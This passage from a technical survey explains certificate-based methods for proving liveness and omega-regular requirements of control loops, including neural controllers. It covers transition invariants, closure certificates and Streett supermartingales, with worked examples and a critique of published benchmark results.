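For temporal requirements, Podelski and Rybalchenko combine the system with a Büchi automaton for the bad runs. A pair consisting of a state and a later state then has to lie in a finite union of well-founded relations only if both automaton states are accepting. This also covers cases where counting visits fails because the number of visits depends on the starting state and has no common bound k. Suppose the noise-free running example may start at any real number and must eventually stay in the target. If x and a later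 state y are both outside the target, then |y| is at most |x|/2 and more than 0.6. No infinite chain of such pairs exists, because log₂|x| falls by at least 1 from each state to the next and cannot go below log₂ 0.6.

Transition invariants are still in use. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (2026) proposes them as witnesses that let a second tool check a termination proof independently.

### Why looking for a repeated state is not enough

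For systems with finitely many states, there is a simpler method that turns liveness into safety. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, start from the fact that an infinite run of such a system must repeat a state. If a run can return to a state without having reached the target, it can go round the same cycle forever. Their method adds two things to the system:

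1. A memory that can save one state of the run, at any time.
2. A flag that records whether the run has visited the target.

The safety requirement is that the flag is set whenever the current state equals the saved one. For example, suppose a counter is required to reach -1 eventually, but it runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. If the memory saves the first 0, the counter returns to 0 four steps later with the flag still unset. This violates the safety requirement, so the original requirement fails too.

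The method can give wrong proofs when the state is a real number. In the running example with a steady wind, x' = 0.5x + 0.3, a run from 2 approaches the target forever without entering it or repeating a state. The safety requirement therefore holds, so the method would wrongly prove that the run reaches the target. Random noise also causes problems, because a loop that returns to a state may not take the same path again.

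Dividing the state space into cells makes the number of states finite, but it can create cycles that the real loop does not have. In the noise-free example, a step from 1.4 to 0.7 starts and ends in the cell from 0.6 to 1.6, so the finite model includes a run that stays in this cell forever and never reaches the target. Splitting the cell at 1.2 removes this false cycle. But if the loop may start at any real number, a finite set of cells must include an unbounded one, and halving a large enough state in that cell gives another state in the same cell. No finite division removes this cycle, although every real run eventually leaves the cell.

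In *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic*, Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues describe both problems for systems with infinitely many states. They avoid false cycles by choosing a different finite abstraction for each run, and have used this method to verify several distributed protocols.

In *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues combine finite cells with well-founded relations. When their tool finds a cycle between cells, it checks whether the cycle is real. If it isn't, the tool either refines the cells or looks for a quantity that falls along the cycle but cannot fall forever. In the example above, log₂|x| would rule out the false cycle in the unbounded cell.

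Their tool solved 613 of 835 benchmark problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, while the best earlier method solved 591. The problems included timed systems and ordinary programs, but the benchmark sources did not include neural controllers. The tool can disprove a requirement only by finding a run that ends in an exact cycle, so it would never finish on the steady-wind loop started at 2. It also fails on a small program whose counter changes by -1, +1 and -1 in each round, because the counter rises mid-round even though it falls overall.

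### When reach-avoid is enough

A proof may fail because the problem is too large for the tools or because the method cannot establish the requirement. The tools in the 2026 competition could not prove the full docking problem because of its scale. They handle that type of requirement, and tighter sets might settle the problem. A reach-avoid certificate alone cannot prove "eventually always in the target", however much computing is available, because its conditions also hold for loops that violate this requirement.

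Solving the second problem can make the first one worse. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) represents transition invariants as functions of two states, which doubles the number of variables. For a plant with 12 state variables, splitting each variable's range in half gives 4,096 pieces for single states but about 17 million for pairs of states. This extra work would be wasteful for a requirement that a simpler method can prove.

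Many engineering tasks need only safety or reach-avoid. Docking and landing end on arrival, so the controller's later behavior may not matter. Biere and colleagues note that safety requirements are the most common kind in practice, and that people often limit the number of steps an "eventually" requirement may take. "Serve every request within five seconds" is a safety requirement on a system with a timer. It is also stronger than "serve every request eventually", which allows any finite delay. An engineer who can state a deadline should probably do so.

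A deadline is less suitable when progress depends on something outside the system's control. For example, a drone may be able to correct its position only when it receives a satellite signal, and there may be no fixed limit on the wait. A conditional requirement then fits better, such as "if the signal returns infinitely often, the drone corrects its position infinitely often".

Noise can also make a deadline impossible to guarantee forever. In the noisy running example, the chance that the loop is still outside the target 20 steps after leaving it is at most 2.25 × (7/12)²⁰, or about 0.005%. Over a mission with 1,000 departures, the chance of missing a 20-step deadline at least once is therefore below 5%, which may be acceptable. But each departure has at least a (1/4)²⁰ chance of lasting that long, because any disturbance of at least 0.3 keeps a state above 0.6 from returning to the target.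 Over unlimited time, the loop will, with probability one, return to the target after every departure but miss the deadline at least once.

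## Certificates for all omega-regular requirements and their cost

Since 2023, researchers have published certificates that cover every omega-regular requirement, including the recurrence, persistence and conditional requirements that a reach-avoid proof does not settle. The main kind for loops without noise is the closure certificate, which assigns a number to each pair of states. The main kind for noisy loops is the Streett supermartingale, whose expected value must fall in some regions and may rise in others. Both apply to neural controllers in principle, but most published proofs concern systems with one or two state variables and simple controllers.

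### Closure certificates

Murali and colleagues turned Podelski and Rybalchenko's transition invariants into functions that a computer can search for. Take a noise-free loop x' = g(x) and a region R that runs may visit only finitely often. A closure certificate is a bounded function C(x, y) of two states, together with a number ξ > 0, such that:

1. C(x, g(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. For all states x and y, if C(g(x), y) ≥ 0, then C(x, y) ≥ 0.
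3. For every starting state x₀ and all states y and z in R, if C(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and C(y, z) ≥ 0, then C(x₀, z) ≤ C(x₀, y) - ξ.

By induction, conditions 1 and 2 make C(x, y) non-negative whenever a run can get from x to y in one or more steps. Suppose a run from x₀ visits R at y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. By condition 3, C(x₀, yᵢ) falls by at least ξ from each visit to the next. If the visits never stopped, C(x₀, yᵢ) would eventually be negative, which is impossible because the run reaches every yᵢ from x₀. The run therefore visits R only finitely many times.

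In the noise-free running example, let the requirement be "eventually always target", so that R is everything outside the target, and let runs start anywhere in [-4, 4]. The state halves at each step, so any later state y has |y| ≤ |x|/2. This suggests the function |x|/2 - |y|, which is non-negative for exactly these pairs and therefore meets conditions 1 and 2. But it fails condition 3, because it rises from one visit to the next. A function that works is

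C(x, y) = |y| if |y| ≤ |x|/2, and -1 otherwise

| Step of the run from x₀ = 4 | State y | \|x₀\|/2 - \|y\| | C(x₀, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 (in the target) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

C has the same sign as the failed candidate, so it also meets conditions 1 and 2. If y and z are both outside the target and C(y, z) ≥ 0, then |y| is at least 2|z|. C therefore falls by at least |z|, which is more than 0.6, so condition 3 holds with ξ = 0.6.

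With the usual starting set [1, 2], even |x|/2 - |y| passes. Every state after the start is at most 1 in size, and every state after that is at most 0.5, so condition 3 has no two visits to compare. A certificate can therefore pass on a small starting set and fail on a larger one.

Murali and colleagues require C to be bounded, but the argument needs only C(x₀, y₁) to be finite. Without the boundedness requirement, the same C also works if the example may start at any real number. Certificates that count visits up to a fixed limit cannot prove that case.

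For a general requirement, C also depends on the states of a Büchi automaton that accepts the bad runs, and R consists of the automaton's accepting states, as in the certificates that count visits. Murali and colleagues prove that a closure certificate exists whenever the older method of placing barriers between transitions succeeds.

### What it costs to work with pairs

For a plant with n state variables, C takes 2n plant variables as input, and condition 3 involves three plant states at once. If the automaton has three states, C consists of nine functions, one for each ordered pair of automaton states.

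Sum-of-squares programming is one example of how this affects the search. To test whether a polynomial of degree 4 in n variables is a sum of squares, a solver looks for a square matrix with (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 rows. For 12 state variables, a condition on single states needs 91 rows, a condition on pairs needs 325, and a condition on triples needs 703. Because the matrix is square, the one for triples has about 60 times as many entries as the one for single states.

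In return, a closure certificate can sometimes be a simpler function than a barrier. Suppose runs start at 1, 3 or 5, states 2 and 4 are unsafe, and every state moves to 0. A polynomial barrier needs a high degree because it must be positive at 2 and 4 but not at 1, 3 or 5. The linear function C(x, y) = -y works as a closure certificate, since among non-negative states it marks only y = 0 as reachable. Murali and colleagues extend this example to show that, for any degree d, some safe system has a linear closure certificate but no polynomial barrier of degree d.

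Their experimental evidence for this advantage is weaker. On a one-variable oscillator model, they found the closure certificate 10 - 4.094y in about 10 minutes, while their linear program for a linear barrier had no solution. But this certificate does not depend on x, so it shows only that no step ends above 2.4426, just below the unsafe set. The function x - 2.44 shows the same thing and meets the usual barrier conditions, because runs start below 1.75 and no step ends above about 2.16. The linear program probably used the stricter condition that a barrier never rises.

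Two further experiments had two state variables each. Proving safety for a pair of oscillators took about an hour and 50 minutes. The other experiment concerned two heated rooms that start between 21 and 24 degrees, with a linear formula as the heating controller. Proving that the temperatures are in the band from 20 to 26 degrees only finitely often took about an hour and a half.

To make the search manageable, Murali and colleagues fixed a template, meaning a formula with unknown coefficients, and replaced condition 3 with a single inequality:

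C(x₀, y) - C(x₀, z) - ξ ≥ aC(x₀, y) + bC(y, z)

The numbers a and b are fixed and non-negative. If both terms on the right are non-negative, condition 3 follows. But the inequality must also hold for pairs that no run connects, which rules out some valid certificates. In the running example, taking x₀ = 4, y = 4 and z = 2 requires a > 3, while y = 2 and z = 1 requires a < 0.5. So C fails the inequality, although it is a correct certificate. C also jumps at |y| = |x|/2, so no polynomial or ReLU network can represent it exactly.

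When no single function of the chosen template works, several functions together may still enclose the reachable pairs. This makes more properties provable without raising the degree of the polynomials, but it adds unknowns to the search.

### Closure certificates for neural controllers

*Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) represents C as a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The method needs only the next state from chosen sample states and a limit on how fast the next state can change, not the plant's equations. Because it treats the loop as a black box, it works the same way whether or not the controller is a neural network.

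The method divides the state space into cells of width h and trains C until the conditions hold with margin η at every cell centre. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the expressions in the conditions. Every state is within h/2 of a cell centre, so the conditions hold everywhere if Lh/2 ≤ η.

| System | State variables | Cell width h | L | Lh/2 | Margin η | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
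| Oscillator | 1 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 5 hours |
| Two heated rooms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.2 | About 4 hours |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 0.05 | 1.002 | 0.025 | 0.2 | Not stated |

The pendulum's angle and velocity start within 0.21 of zero. The proof shows that both always stay within 0.52 and that the pendulum enters a small box, where both lie between 0.1 and 0.15, only finitely often. Nadali and colleagues instead word the requirement so that runs may visit the rest of the safe region only finitely often. No run could meet that version, because the pendulum would eventually have to stay in the box, and the angle grows at every step there until it leaves. The safety part of the rooms example is also trivial, because the unsafe temperatures lie outside the state space.

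The guarantee depends on the value of L, which Nadali and colleagues estimate. If the true value is much larger than their estimate, the conditions could fail between cell centres. The other obstacle is the size of the grid. The pendulum's state space has about 1,000 cells, which gives a million pairs and about 85 million triples of a starting state and two later states. A system with four variables and the same number of cells along each axis would have about a million cells and 10¹² pairs.

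In *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) use closure certificates to prove that control loops with neural controllers meet omega-regular requirements when there is no noise, and meet them with probability one when there is. They report that their prototype works on several popular benchmarks, and they outline an extension to probabilities below one.

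Three of the same researchers later wrote a tutorial on these certificates. *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents two representative kinds, the barrier function and the reward martingale. The reward martingale bounds how much disturbances to the state can change the total reward a controller collects. Neither is a general omega-regular certificate, so safety and robustness are probably still the more settled part of the subject.

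All these methods check a given controller. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) adapts the conditions to find a controller as well. It gives separate conditions for visiting a set finitely often and for visiting it infinitely often, and combines them for general omega-regular requirements.

### Streett supermartingales

For noisy loops, Abate and colleagues attach one non-negative function V to each Streett pair (A, B). The pair requires the loop to visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. V's expected value at the next step must stay within limits set by some positive numbers ε and M. The table lists the conditions and shows how they apply to two versions of the running example. In the recurrence version, the noise lies in [-0.6, 0.6], and the loop must keep returning to the target. In the persistence version, the noise lies in [-0.3, 0.3], and the loop must eventually stay in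 the target.

| Present state | Expected next value of V | Recurrence, V = x²/4 | Persistence, V = x² outside the target and 0 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A but not in B | At most V - ε | Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.0375 | Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.24 |
| In B | At most V + M | Inside the target, V rises by at most 0.03 | No such states |
| In neither | At most V | No such states | Inside the target, V stays at 0 |

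A Streett supermartingale bounds only the average number of visits, so it can prove the persistence version, which counting visits could not. From x = 2, V starts at 4, so the loop spends on average at most 4/0.24 ≈ 17 steps outside the target.

To see why the conditions work, suppose a run visits B only finitely often. Then V can gain only a finite amount in B, and elsewhere it does not rise on average. Each visit to A outside B lowers V by at least ε on average, and V cannot go below zero, so there can be only finitely many such visits. Because the conditions hold only on average, the full proof uses Robbins and Siegmund's theorem, by which, with probability one, the required falls in V have a finite total whenever the permitted rises do.

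A single function can therefore prove a requirement even when neither half is certain to hold. An example is the earlier process that counts up through the positive integers or down through the odd negative ones, depending on a coin toss. Its requirement is the pair in which A is the set of non-negative numbers and B is the set of even numbers. The function V equals 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. It falls by 1 at every positive odd number, rises by 1 at even numbers, and stays at 1 along the negative branch, so it meets all the conditions whichever way the coin lands.

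The conditions need to hold only on a supporting invariant, a set that contains the start and that no run leaves. The earlier loop that starts at 100 and must settle between -1 and 1 shows why this matters. Its automaton is in q₀ while the value is too high, in q₁ while it is inside the band, and in q₂ after any drop below -1. Abate and colleagues use this certificate:

| Automaton state | States x in the invariant | V |
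|---|---|---|
| q₀ | x ≥ -0.2 | x + 1 |
| q₁ | -0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 | 0 |
| q₂ | None | – |

The run may visit q₀ and q₂ only finitely often. V falls by at least 0.5 in q₀, but no non-negative function can keep falling by that much in q₂, because the automaton never leaves q₂ once it enters. The invariant therefore has to show that the loop never reaches q₂. It also shows that the loop never returns from q₁ to q₀, since that would require a value of at least 1.

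### Finding the functions automatically

Abate and colleagues search for V and the invariant at the same time, using one linear function per automaton state and an invariant with flat sides. Each condition then has the form "if these linear inequalities hold for x, so does this one", and must be true for infinitely many x. Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, reduces this to finding finitely many non-negative weights. In the example above, the condition that V falls in q₀ for x ≥ 1 simplifies to 0.5x ≥ 0.5, which follows from multiplying x ≥ 1 by the weight 0.5. An SMT solver can search for the weights and the unknown coefficients together.

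The tool solved 11 problems in 0.09 to 29 seconds each, covering requirements from plain safety to conditional ones. In one problem, a room loses heat to its surroundings and its temperature fluctuates randomly. In 4.1 seconds, the tool found a heating controller and a proof that the temperature eventually stays within 3 degrees of the desired value. In a harder version, the room must always stay below 310 kelvin, and if it is too cold infinitely often, it must also be too hot infinitely often. This took 28.6 seconds, or 4.6 seconds when the user supplied both a controller rule that already ensured safety and a matching invariant.

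None of these systems has a neural controller. A linear plant controlled by a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the method could in principle handle it. But each combination of active and inactive neurons may need its own set of conditions, and even a small network can have very many combinations. The solver also needs a formula for the expected next value of V. In nearly all the tests, the tool obtained this formula by using noise with finitely many possible values.

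### When the requirement holds only with some probability

Two certificates from 2025 prove that a system meets an omega-regular requirement with a stated probability. Both show that a run stays in a region with high probability, and that a run that stays there meets the requirement.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) adds one non-negative function V₀ to the Streett supermartingales. V₀ must be at least 1 outside a region I, and inside I its expected next value must be at most its current value. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the starting value of V₀, by the same bound that underlies reach-avoid supermartingales. The Streett conditions need to hold only inside I.

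The main example is a gambler who wins a euro with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49 in each round, and who stops permanently at zero. The requirement is to reach zero, which has probability (49/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.6703 from a start at 10 euros. No ranking supermartingale works over all amounts, because the gambler may keep getting richer forever. If the set I contains the amounts below a limit y, and x is the gambler's current amount, then y - x falls by 0.02 per round on average inside I, so the gambler must reach zero or leave I. With the best V₀ for each limit, the certified probability is about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200.

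Abate and colleagues prove that this kind of decomposition can always come as close to the true probability as desired. The proof applies to any requirement that does not depend on finite prefixes, which includes every Streett condition:

1. Let p(x) be the probability that a run from x meets the requirement. By a theorem of Lévy, p tends to 1 along runs that succeed and to 0 along runs that fail, with probability one.
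2. Choose a small error δ, and let I be the set of states where p(x) is at least δ.
3. If a run stays in I forever, p cannot tend to 0 along it, so the run succeeds with probability one.
4. If a run leaves I, its chance of success at that moment is below δ. Runs that leave and still succeed therefore have a total probability of at most δ.

So the probability of staying in I is at least the true probability minus δ, but the theorem shows only that I exists. For a neural controller, p(x) will rarely have a usable formula, and finding I directly would require solving the original problem.

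The automatic search uses polynomials. Higher degrees give better bounds but take longer. The table also covers a second requirement, that the same gambler reach 100 euros from 50 without first falling below 10.

| Degree | Proved probability of ending at zero | Time | Proved range for reaching 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 0.380 | 9 s | 0.610 to 1 | 5 s |
| 3 | At least 0.545 | 10 s | 0.709 to 0.974 | 7 s |
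| 4 | At least 0.601 | 24 s | 0.776 to 0.908 | 12 s |
| 5 | At least 0.621 | 88 s | 0.807 to 0.880 | 59 s |
| True value | 0.670 | – | 0.828 | – |

The upper limits, which come from proving a lower bound for the negated requirement, help explain low results. If a tool proves a lower bound of only 61% for a controller that needs 90%, an upper limit below 90% shows that the controller is at fault, while an upper limit near 100% leaves open whether the controller or the proof method is too weak.

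Henzinger and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It can make nondeterministic choices in its first part, but once it enters its second part it stays there and is deterministic. For "eventually always p", the choice is when to move to an accepting state, which should happen once p will hold from then on. If p is ever false after the move, the automaton fails permanently. The certificate must include a rule that decides when to move based on the current state. Any rule gives a valid lower bound, but a bad rule can make the bound useless. For example, if the automaton never moves, the bound is zero even when the requirement always holds.

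Their certificate combines a safety function and a liveness function. The safety function starts at or below some negative number η. As long as it is at most zero, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes in one step must lie in an interval of length M. The probability of failure is then at most

exp(8ηε/M²)

For the random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and stops moving above 100, the safety function can be x - 100. Its value starts at -97 or below, and each step changes it by between -2 and 1, with an average fall of 0.5, so M = 3. The bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The exponential function used earlier gave a bound below 10⁻⁶⁴, but a linear function is much easier for a solver to find.

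Requiring the safety function to keep falling is a serious restriction for physical systems. A function with a lower bound cannot fall by ε on average forever, so a run must eventually leave the region where the condition applies. Every polynomial has a lower bound on a bounded region, so if a controller keeps its plant in such a region, no polynomial certificate of this kind can prove a positive probability. These certificates therefore fail on the noisy running example, which never leaves [-2, 2]. Abate and colleagues only require that V₀ not rise on average, so for this loop V₀ can be 0 on [-2, 2] and 1 elsewhere, which proves a probability of one.

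Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks. They assume that polynomial inequalities describe the system and the controller, and they search for polynomial certificates of a chosen degree.

### Which true requirements have a certificate

Some requirements hold with probability one but have no Streett supermartingale. If B is empty, the conditions imply that the expected number of visits to A is at most the starting value of V divided by ε. For the earlier gambler, who plays with a fair coin until falling into debt, the expected number of rounds is infinite. Therefore, no Streett supermartingale can prove that this gambler eventually stays in debt forever, although this happens with probability one.

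This gap also affects the quantitative version. Abate and colleagues can choose a region I whose probability is as close as desired to the true one, but the Streett conditions inside I may still have no solution. Their completeness result is therefore relative to the rule used inside I.

The 2026 proof rules of Abate and Ichtchenko add a set J from which a return to A is uncertain. For countably infinite state spaces, the rules are complete for requirements that hold with probability one, and complete up to any chosen error for other probabilities. This result does not cover the usual model of a neural controller, because the state of a physical plant usually consists of real numbers, which form an uncountable set. Completeness also does not guarantee that the functions are easy to find or small enough to check.

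Completeness is also a weaker guarantee for automatic tools than for the rules themselves. Given enough time, the searches of Abate and colleagues find a certificate if one exists in the chosen template. If they find none, the requirement may still be true, and a template with a higher degree or more pieces might prove it.

### Bringing the noisy certificates to neural controllers

The table compares the published tests.

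| Certificate | Systems tested | Neural controller | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure certificates of Murali and colleagues | One or two state variables, no noise | No | Known equations, fixed template |
| Neural closure certificates | One or two state variables, no noise | In one of three tests | Sampled next states, estimated Lipschitz constant |
| Closure certificates of Wang and colleagues | Several benchmarks, with and without noise | Yes | With noise, the proof is for probability one |
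| Streett supermartingales | Random walks, room heating and similar | No | Piecewise linear system and template |
| Quantitative Streett supermartingales | Random walks and similar | No | Polynomial template |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingales | Random walks | No | Polynomial system and template |

The assumptions in the last three rows come from the search methods, not from the conditions. Abate describes neural proofs, which avoid these assumptions by applying the usual loop of learner and verifier to the conditions for the chosen requirement, with an SMT solver as the verifier. Each condition concerns a single step, as with reach-avoid supermartingales, so the grid check of Žikelić and colleagues should also work, with one copy of the grid for each automaton state.

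Recurrence is probably the easiest requirement to check this way. Its pair is (all states, B), so V must fall by ε outside B and may rise by M inside it. Both conditions leave room for the error between grid points. A persistence pair (A, ∅) is harder because the expected value must not rise at all outside A, and any grid check with a positive error margin fails wherever V stays exactly level. In the running example, V is 0 throughout the target, so one would have to fix V there in advance and prove separately that the loop does not leave the target. Mandal and colleagues similarly fixed parts of their certificate when they verified the docking controller.

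Researchers have also developed neural certificates for temporal logic in hardware verification, where a design's state consists of bits. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* describes this approach as neural model checking. A network learns a ranking function from random executions of the design, and a checker tests whether the function is valid. Earlier work on this approach dealt only with liveness. The network here is the certificate and the system is a digital circuit, so success on large designs would not show that the method can handle a neural controller with a continuous plant.
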